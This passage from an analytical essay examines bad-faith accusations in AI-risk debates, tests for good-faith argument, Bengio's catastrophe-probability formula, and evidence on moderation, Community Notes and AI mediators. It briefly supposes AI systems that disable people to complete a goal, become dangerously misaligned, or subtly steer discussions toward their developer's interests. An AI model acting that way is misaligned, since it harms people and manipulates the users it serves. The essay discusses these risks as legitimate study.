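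The claim that a plot would be stupid is the weakest of the three, because people do carry out bad plans. Leading the Future's network backed candidates in three competitive general-election races and lost all three, according to Gage. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that one of its donors, Ron Conway, regretted giving it money. Still, warnings can backfire. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and a government that considers a model dangerous can restrict it. In June 2026 the US stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and it lifted its controls only after the company added safeguards.

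Together, Alexander's reasons make it very unlikely that companies made up the fear of extinction. They don't rule out the modest version of the capture charge, in which companies believe their own warnings and also lobby for rules that suit them. Readers can test that version only by checking what particular proposals would cost each company.

### Ten thousand posts against AI safety

The main accusation in the other direction came from Tyler Johnston, who asked whether the backlash against AI safety in September 2026 was spontaneous. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing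 that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

Each line of attack existed before the resignation thread of 8 September but became much more common right after it. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, published a few days later, also drew attention to METR. He found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House or to industry political groups, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. He concluded that critics who accuse safety advocates of running a paid campaign often belong to one themselves.

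His evidence about who posted is useful, but the spike proves less than it seems to. Suppose these accounts normally write 1,000 posts about AI a week and 50 of them, or 5%, attack safety advocates. If a huge news story leads them to write 6,000 posts the next week and the share stays at 5%, there will be 300 attacks. That is a sixfold increase, although nobody has coordinated anything or become more hostile. A rise in the share of posts that were attacks would be better evidence of a campaign.

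The method also shapes the result, because a search for particular attacks will find them, and accounts chosen for spreading a message will turn out to have spread it. Johnston didn't run the same searches on people who defend AI safety, so he can't show that the critics were unusually organised. Some supporters of the resignation thread had prepared for it too. Johnston campaigns on AI safety himself, which is a reason to check his choice of accounts, just as he would check an industry lobbyist's.

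He was fair in some respects. He wrote that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and deserve scepticism, and he named critics with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. He also found a few people on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype.

His nine categories mix different kinds of posts. "Doomer cult" is an insult, but the view that existing liability law is good enough is an ordinary position on regulation, and it may be right even if an industry lobbyist tweets it. Criticism of METR can be irrelevant or reasonable. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticises METR because its chief executive supports open borders and because it works with RAND, a research organisation with a lot of federal funding. The chief executive's views on immigration have nothing to do with whether METR measures AI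 correctly. But the article also raises the question of whether supposedly neutral evaluators should have a mandatory place inside AI companies, and people who trust METR should be able to answer that.

The groups Johnston named describe their aims differently. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Axios that it was building a bench of "pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Foundation for Freedom Online says it fears a new class of partisan experts like the ones it blames for censorship on social media. Someone could sincerely believe in either aim and still repeat an ally's talking point. To show that the whole campaign was in bad faith, a critic would need evidence such as messages in which the participants admit they don't believe what they post.

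### Did safety researchers hide what they thought?

Some people who worry about AI have accused their own colleagues of misleading the public. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe wrote that too many people in AI safety privately thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but asked in public for weaker measures. According to Leahy and Gabe, these people considered a stop infeasible and feared losing influence if they voiced an extreme view. Leahy and Gabe argued that even without outright lies, hiding beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying.

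Coxon's accusation is almost the reverse of Sacks's. Sacks says that AI company leaders exaggerate their fears, while Coxon wrote that executives tone theirs down when they talk to the press. Some leaders may exaggerate while others tone down, and one person may sound more alarmed to a senator than to a customer. But nobody can overstate and understate the same fear to the same audience, so a reader who believes both accusations about Amodei should ask for examples of each.

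Some of Leahy and Gabe's colleagues accepted part of the criticism. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, a participant called OliviaJ agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. But OliviaJ thought it was wrong to call this lying and cowardice. Since moving to Washington, OliviaJ had also become more sympathetic to people who work with governments.

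Others replied that Leahy and Gabe had mistaken disagreement for dishonesty. Someone who asks for safety tests instead of a halt may sincerely think tests are the better policy, or that a halt would fail because other countries wouldn't join. Critics also pointed out that company leaders make it easier for people like Leahy to be heard by even acknowledging the danger.

I think the charge is right in fewer cases. An adviser who spends a meeting with a minister on safety tests hasn't deceived anybody by not mentioning the risk of extinction. But if the minister asks, "Do you think we should stop building this?" and the adviser privately thinks yes, an answer that mentions only tests is misleading, even if every word is true. A list of arguments that leaves out the one that persuaded the speaker is also misleading. As with selectively shared studies, the listener needs to know what the speaker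 left out.

Hiding a view for tactical reasons is also risky in practice, because the speaker has to predict how the audience would react to the honest version. The political response to Coxon's blunt thread suggests that such predictions can be badly wrong.

### Five tests a reader can apply

Since readers can't see what a speaker believes, they have to judge what the speaker does. Five questions help:

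1. Does the speaker state the opponent's view in a form that the opponent accepts?
2. Does the speaker correct errors?
3. Does the speaker disclose interests?
4. Does the speaker apply one standard to both sides?
5. Does the speaker say what would change their mind?

LeCun and Bengio are good examples because both have argued in public for years.

| Test | LeCun | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| States the other view fairly | Often not. In 2023 he wrote that a belief in sudden superintelligence was the "only" reason people feared AI. | Mostly. Zador accepted much of his 2019 summary, although LeCun corrected one part. |
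| Corrects errors | Unclear. In 2019 he answered Russell's point about Facebook but not his question about climate change. | Yes, on timing. He says he had wrongly expected such abilities to be decades away. |
| Discloses interests | Partly. His job at Meta was public, but his 2023 post attacked rivals' lobbying without mentioning Meta. | Mostly. His research and his role in the international safety report are public. |
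| Applies one standard | Mixed. He questioned his rivals' motives but not Meta's, yet he later defended Anthropic's right to offer its models abroad. | Mostly. He warned governments not to listen only to technology companies, including those that share his fears. |
| Says what would change his mind | Partly. In 2019 he named the kind of machine that would be dangerous. | Partly. He would accept a strong argument that catastrophe is impossible, which is a lot to ask. |

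LeCun's claim about sudden superintelligence fails the first test because Russell's coffee robot doesn't need to become superintelligent overnight, or at all, to have a reason to disable someone. He does best on the fourth test. When the US blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, he compared the ban to medieval attempts to suppress the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He had used the same comparison against Anthropic's own lobbying, so he held to his principle even when it helped a company he dislikes.

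Bengio does worst on the last test. He told Business Insider that it was dangerous to dismiss the threat "without any strong evidence that it can't happen". People can rarely prove that something will never happen, and a sceptic could just as easily demand strong evidence that it will. High stakes may justify putting more of the burden on sceptics, but then Bengio should say what evidence short of proof would reassure him.

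Bengio does better overall, which makes him a more reliable guide to the disagreement but doesn't make him right about AI. It also doesn't show that LeCun argues in bad faith, since LeCun has defended the same view for seven years even though it has made him somewhat less popular among other researchers. He seems instead to be confident, impatient and sometimes careless with his opponents' arguments.

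### Where the tests go wrong

A skilled propagandist can pass most of these tests by summarising an opponent politely, correcting a few trivial mistakes, and naming evidence that they know will never turn up. Honest people can also fail some of the tests. Titotal, for example, is anonymous, so readers can't check their interests, but they found a flaw that moved a well-known forecast. An honest writer can also fail the summary test because some opponents will reject any summary of their views, however fair.

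Demanding a single standard of evidence can also mislead. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence that AI will kill everyone than that it sometimes gives wrong answers, because the first claim is far more surprising. Applying the same standard means asking for equally good evidence for equally surprising claims, whoever makes them. A person can also argue in good faith without naming what would change their mind, as with simple arithmetic.

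The tests also require a record of what someone has said. LeCun and Bengio have years of posts and interviews, but most people who reply to a thread have written only a sentence or two. Readers usually can't tell whether such a person is lying, but they don't need to, because they can check the claim if it is specific and ignore it if it isn't.

Even when a reader has a long record to judge from, most people who fail the tests are probably honest. Suppose 10% of the people in a dispute are arguing in bad faith, and 70% of them fail at least three tests, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 70 who are arguing in bad faith and 180 who are honest will fail. Only 28% of those who fail (70 out of 250) are arguing in bad faith, so a reader who publicly called all 250 liars would be wrong about 180 of them.

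## What norms have scientists proposed, and is there evidence that they work?

Most proposals for improving debate about AI risk address people's conduct rather than their motives, because readers can rarely prove bad faith. They cover how people speak, state their claims and treat opponents, and where they argue. Researchers have tested some of these ideas, but almost never on arguments about AI risk.

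### Humility about claims, caution about decisions

Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, asked researchers on both sides, himself included, to avoid overconfident statements and accept that they might be wrong. He had in mind his own mistake of "somehow looking the other way" after he read Russell's 2019 book before publication and understood its argument about losing control of AI. He thinks this reaction is natural, because it is painful to suspect that your life's work could do great harm. He also thinks that keeping an open mind rules out both being certain of doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction, and points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction.

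Bengio also distinguished caution in science from caution in decisions. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. His colleague Leo Szilard recalled that Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down this possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's approach suits a journal article, but Szilard's is better suited to government decisions. It is therefore consistent for a researcher to call the evidence for loss of control weak and still ask for safety rules.

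A demand for humility can lead people to misstate their views, though. Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of disaster, would mislead people if he gave a lower probability to seem modest, and so would LeCun, who is confident in the other direction, if he gave a higher one. It makes more sense to ask them for their reasons than for a milder conclusion.

### Does humility make scientists more convincing?

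*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 participants. In one study, 317 people read about an invented scientist researching treatments for long COVID. A colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" in one version, and not afraid to assert what she knows in another. A third version mentioned neither.

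On a seven-point scale, readers rated the humble scientist 6.43 for trustworthiness, the neutral one 6.17 and the arrogant one 5.62. The gap between humble and neutral could be due to chance, although a similar experiment with a psychologist found a clear one. Readers did not believe the humble scientist's research significantly more than the neutral one's in either experiment. Arrogance therefore seems to reduce trust in a scientist more reliably than humility increases it.

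Those articles described the scientist's character. In the last study, 679 people read an interview in which the scientist talked about the benefits of taking a break from social media. The interview is closer to what a researcher can do in a post.

| What the scientist added | Seems humble (1 to 5) | Seems trustworthy (1 to 7) | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | 6.05 | 5.39 |
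| Willingness to change their mind and share credit | 3.97 | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 3.82 | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 3.93 | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust were too small to be significant. But readers believed the research less when the scientist explained its limits.

Koetke and colleagues call this a backfire, which is right if the aim is to persuade. But if the aim is to inform, people should believe a study less when they learn about its weaknesses. A more useful test would be whether readers ended up with a more accurate view, which the experiment didn't show.

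The result may explain why researchers leave out their doubts. In Science News' *Scientists should report results with intellectual humility. Here's how*, the psychologist Rink Hoekstra said that scientists are implicitly taught "to brag about our results". A safety researcher who writes "this happened only in an artificial test" will probably alarm fewer people than one who leaves that out. None of the five studies was about AI, and none included an opponent who could quote the admission against the scientist.

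### Replacing labels with numbers

Rob Bensinger wanted people on Twitter to stop sorting one another into doomers and accelerationists. He made a chart of questions about AI, called an "AI views snapshot", for people to fill in with their probabilities and share. By comparing charts, people can find disagreements with those who share their label and broad agreement with those who have the opposite one. There don't seem to be any studies of whether people who fill in such a chart argue better afterwards.

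Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, went further and gave a formula for combining the answers. He asked readers for the probability of four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build an AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
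- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four probabilities, the risk of catastrophe is roughly

*a* × (1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)) × (1 − *d*).

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio didn't fill in any numbers, so the ones below are invented.

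| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 12% |
| Less worried person | 50% | 60% | 50% | 95% | 2% |

For the worried person, the middle part is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12. If these two people exchanged only their final numbers, they might argue about whether superhuman AI is coming or whether anyone would misuse it. The table shows that they agree on both, so they should talk about defences instead.

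The formula also shows why Bengio wants to limit access to such systems. He wrote that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. With the worried person's numbers, the risk falls from 12% to about 0.024%, a factor of about 500. But this assumes that each person with access is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others, and that the few who keep access are no more dangerous than average.

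Statement D is worded to cover only existing defences. LeCun expects people to build new ones, such as AIs that police other AIs, so he could accept a low *d* and still not be worried. The formula also treats B and C as independent. If carelessness about access leads to both, they will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one will be lower than 80%. In the extreme case where C never happens without B, that chance is 60%, and the risk falls from 12% to 9%.

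### When a number claims too much

Critics often object that stated probabilities make a guess look like a measurement. Bengio's own estimates are an example. In his essay on psychology, he expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. In his question-and-answer page, he gave the same range for superhuman AI with 95% confidence. The two estimates are compatible, since he thinks human-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, but it is hard to believe that the extra 5 percentage points reflect anything he had learned.

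Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. If the worried person can only narrow *d* to between 50% and 95%, the risk is between 20% and 2%. "2–20%, depending mostly on whether our defences work" is more informative than "12%" and harder to turn into a misleading headline.

Combining several people's answers can create a second kind of false precision. Suppose one expert gives *a* as 90% and *d* as 50%, another gives 10% for both, and both think there is an 80% chance of at least one of B and C. Multiplying each expert's answers gives risks of 36% and 0.8%, which average 18.4%. Averaging their answers to each question first gives 50% for *a* and 30% for *d*, and therefore a risk of only 12%. Bengio recommends averaging the final products, which is correct here because it keeps each expert's answers together. A newspaper that reported only the average answer to each question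 would make the experts look less worried than they are.

Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. "A serious risk" could mean 2% or 50%, and people who hear it will supply their own number. I think a probability is worth stating when it comes with a definite outcome, a time frame, and the one or two assumptions that affect it most.

### How to treat an opponent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed four steps for criticising someone, which he adapted from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

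1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way themselves.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially ones that most people wouldn't accept.
3. Say what you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

In 2019, LeCun could have answered Russell by saying that a robot doesn't need a survival instinct to disable someone, because the goal of delivering the coffee is enough. He could have added that they agreed nobody could foresee every effect of an objective, and then argued that designers would correct the objective in time. That reply would have kept his whole case without the argument about emotions. Bengio's summary in the same thread did part of this for both men.

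There don't seem to be any experiments on Dennett's rules in arguments about AI. Following the rules also takes more room than a short post allows, and an audience that wants a fight may find the result dull.

Among norms of this kind, looking for cruxes has the best evidence, which comes from the eight-week adversarial collaboration. Its participants learned to state each other's views well but hardly changed their own. Cruxes are therefore better used to find out what people disagree about than to bring them to agreement.

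*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the split between people who work on present harms such as discrimination and people who work on the risk of losing control of AI is partly a stereotype. The two camps differ about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but both distrust technology companies and want to tackle causes such as competitive pressure and weak accountability. When everyone has to pick a side, there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because nobody expected it.

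The essay lists attempts to bring the groups together, including informal sessions at conferences and a workshop at Stanford, but gives no evidence that these changed anything. It also describes how asking people for their cruxes can go wrong. Some people worried about uncontrollable AI went to AI ethics conferences and asked researchers there to justify dismissing the danger. The questioners may have considered this normal, but the researchers felt interrogated. It is better to give your own crux before asking for someone else's.

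### Does civility protect the powerful?

A norm of politeness can favour whoever already has influence. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some people who raised concerns about biased algorithms lost their jobs for it, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. If someone then tells them to be more constructive, they may reasonably feel that the company is getting protection it didn't give them. According to the essay, some of them first want others to concede that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

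Politeness can also hide alarm that the facts justify. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe misleads people by saying only "I have some concerns". Bengio's call for humility didn't rule out strong words, since he himself called the possibilities "truly horrible".

Both problems get smaller if the norm restricts personal attacks and not conclusions. A moderator can remove "You're a sociopath," which is a stranger's diagnosis, without protecting the company from criticism, as long as "Your company is taking an unacceptable risk with everyone's lives" stays up. That claim is harsh, but it is about conduct, and readers can ask for the evidence.

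### Standing pages and two-tier forums

Bengio's *FAQ* also illustrates a different solution, which is to answer common objections once and link to the answers. Its 22 questions are written from the viewpoint of someone who sees no need to worry, and include whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI and whether the subject is hype that serves a few companies. Replying individually to 200 people who ask about unplugging, at five minutes each, would take almost 17 hours. Spending two hours on one answer and linking to it would save most of that time.

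Readers who follow the link get a better answer than a tired researcher's 150th reply. But the author chooses the questions, and the answers go out of date. Bengio told readers that ChatGPT wasn't yet dangerous because it wasn't smarter than people. That was reasonable at the time, but readers can't rely on it to judge the agents of 2026. Such a page needs a date on each answer and a place where critics can object. Bengio also asked readers to repeat his poll after reading the arguments and see whether their numbers had changed. If he collected both sets of answers, he could find out which arguments work.

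A two-tier forum, like the one that carried the copied 2019 thread, gives specialists a place to comment apart from everyone else, but readers who skip the public comments can miss many useful ideas. Suppose specialists write 100 comments, 20 of them useful, and the public writes 1,000, 30 of them useful. Someone who reads only the specialists' comments has 91% fewer comments to read but misses 60% of the useful ones.

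A forum for AI researchers might have rejected both titotal and the Reddit user who tried 15 nanoseconds. Volunteers could partly fix this by copying good public comments into the members' discussion. If they picked 60 public comments and 20 of those were useful, members could read 160 comments and find 40 of the 50 useful ones. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing a two-tier forum with an open one.

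### What moderators can achieve

The evidence about moderation is better, but mixed. Matias's *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* describes an experiment on Reddit's science forum, which had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. A random selection of the 2,190 discussions in the experiment displayed the forum's rules at the top. According to *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, those discussions were 70% more likely to attract comments from newcomers, and rule-following rose by about 8%. The rules seem to have reassured people that they could join in without getting abuse.

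For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) put 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. In two of the communities, moderators reminded people to stay civil and turned on Reddit's filters. This had no detectable effect on how toxic the comments were or how evenly people took part. But comments were hardly toxic in any of the communities, so there was little toxicity to reduce. And with only two communities in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

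Paying people $2 for each day they commented spread participation more evenly. People who said in the survey that the discussions were toxic were more likely to post nothing, but among those who did post, people who held that view posted more. A hostile thread about AI could therefore lose its calmer readers while its most combative ones post more, though the comparison doesn't prove that the perceptions caused the behaviour.

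General appeals to users' better nature look even weaker. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people an imitation social media feed after messages that encouraged things like empathy, calm or concern for their reputation. None of the seven messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts.

In the successful trial, specific rules appeared where people were about to comment. A researcher can easily do the same by starting a thread with "Please say which step you disagree with. I'll hide insults." No experiment has tested that exact request.

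### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one side to use notes to attack the other, but *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites research showing that contributors are more likely to write negative notes on posts by people from the other party.

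Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared the 6,757 posts that had a note attached with similar posts that didn't.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
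| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. If a note prevents 46.1% of later reposts but only 11.6% of all reposts, only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when it appeared (11.6/46.1). However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions a team that first reported a 61% drop in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement.

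X has since used AI to make the notes faster. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI program wrote 52% of the notes X showed widely in June 2026. The daily number of notes that people found helpful has grown by 86% since X let AI programs write notes. People still decide which notes appear. Among notes by human writers that had received enough attention, raters found 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, and reached no verdict on the rest.

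For AI risk, notes should work on claims that both sides can check. Users could have added a note that Coxon hadn't spent three years at Anthropic, or that a survey asked about disempowerment as well as extinction. A note couldn't settle whether AI will kill everyone, because LeCun's admirers and Yudkowsky's would rate it differently. As AI risk becomes more partisan, they may also disagree about notes on simpler facts. The company that runs the AI note writer also develops the AI model Grok, so it has an interest in what people believe about AI. Publishing the code and leaving the final choice to human raters reduces that problem, but a study of notes on posts about AI would be useful.

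### AI as a mediator

Some researchers hope AI can improve the discussion itself. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind and named after a philosopher of public debate. It works like this:

1. Each member of a group writes down an opinion.
2. The AI drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
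3. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts, then holds a simulated election.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the AI revises it.

Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward. But the AI is designed to produce statements that people will accept, which may not be true. Alexander and Pinker could probably both sign a statement that AI is dangerous and governments should regulate it. That would be useful to a legislator, but it would hide their disagreement about extinction.

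Two experiments tested AI that takes part in a live discussion. In one, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), members of 281 groups had to share information to choose the best city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. Such a facilitator could help an engineer and a safety researcher who have seen different evidence.

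In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities. AI facilitation didn't significantly bring groups closer to agreement, but it moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having the AI facilitator, mostly because it seemed inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

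That is worrying for a debate about AI companies, since a company's own model could push the discussion slightly in its favour and still leave everyone feeling heard. An AI mediator would be safer if it only asked questions and listed points of disagreement, and if people could check its summary against the transcript. None of these experiments involved AI risk, or experts who had been arguing for years.

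### When silence does harm

Experiments on vaccines and genetically modified food suggest that the old advice to ignore trolls, which many researchers follow, can be a mistake. In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, Schmid and Betsch (2019) ran six experiments and found that leaving a science denier unanswered damaged the audience's attitudes.

Rudeness made little difference to how persuasive rebuttals were in four experiments by Schmid and Werner (2023), reported in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*. The experiments showed made-up social media exchanges to 3,226 Americans. In the third, people who saw a polite rebuttal of misinformation about a vaccine were about 7 points more favourable to the vaccine, on a 100-point scale, than people who saw no reply. For a rebuttal with insults and swearing, the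 gain was about 5.5 points, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. But readers thought the hostile speakers were less competent, which matters to anyone who wants people to listen to them again. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* found that answering memes with memes may also be counter-productive, so jokes may not be a safe alternative.

These results apply directly to false statements of fact, such as a wrong date or an invented quotation, but much less to claims like "AI will probably be fine". Nobody has evidence about superintelligence comparable to the overwhelming scientific evidence for vaccines, so neither side can treat the other as science deniers.

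The participants had also all seen the misinformation already, whereas on a real platform a reply can show it to new people. Suppose 1,000 people have seen a false claim that moves each of them 10 points towards a mistaken view, and a good reply reverses 7 of those points. If they all see the reply, it removes 7,000 points of error in total. But if a famous researcher replies by quoting the post to 5,000 followers who hadn't seen it, each of them ends up 3 points closer to the mistaken view, which adds 15,000 points. With these invented numbers, replying helps only if it shows the claim to fewer than about 2,300 new people. Replying underneath the post, without quoting it to one's own followers, avoids most of the harm.

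The World Health Organization gives similar advice on responding to vaccine deniers. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* summarises it as not giving the denier centre stage, and then either stating the facts or exposing the trick in the argument. One such trick is to demand that vaccines be 100% safe, which no medical product is. Demanding proof that AI can never cause a catastrophe is similar.

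### Whether to answer, correct, move or leave

A researcher with 300 replies and half an hour can take the decisions in this order:

1. Answer anyone who has found a possible mistake or named the step they reject. If they are right, say so where the original claim appeared and fix it there. Their fame, manners and job title don't matter.
2. If a reply contains a false statement of fact that many people are seeing, correct it once, with a source and without guessing at motives. When a BBC headline in May 2023 had Bengio feeling "lost" over his life's work, he wrote that he had never said this, gave his actual words and went on to his real subject. If the person repeats the claim, link to the correction. This also deals with most attacks in bad faith, because onlookers get the facts and the attacker doesn't get an argument.
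3. If an honest disagreement is still going after two or three replies each, move it to letters, a shared document or a call. Agree beforehand on the question, and afterwards post a summary that both people accept in the original thread, so that its readers aren't left with the quarrel alone.
4. Leave the rest, including insults, labels and false claims that hardly anyone has seen. If the same objection keeps coming up, put it on a standing page, even if everyone who raised it was rude.
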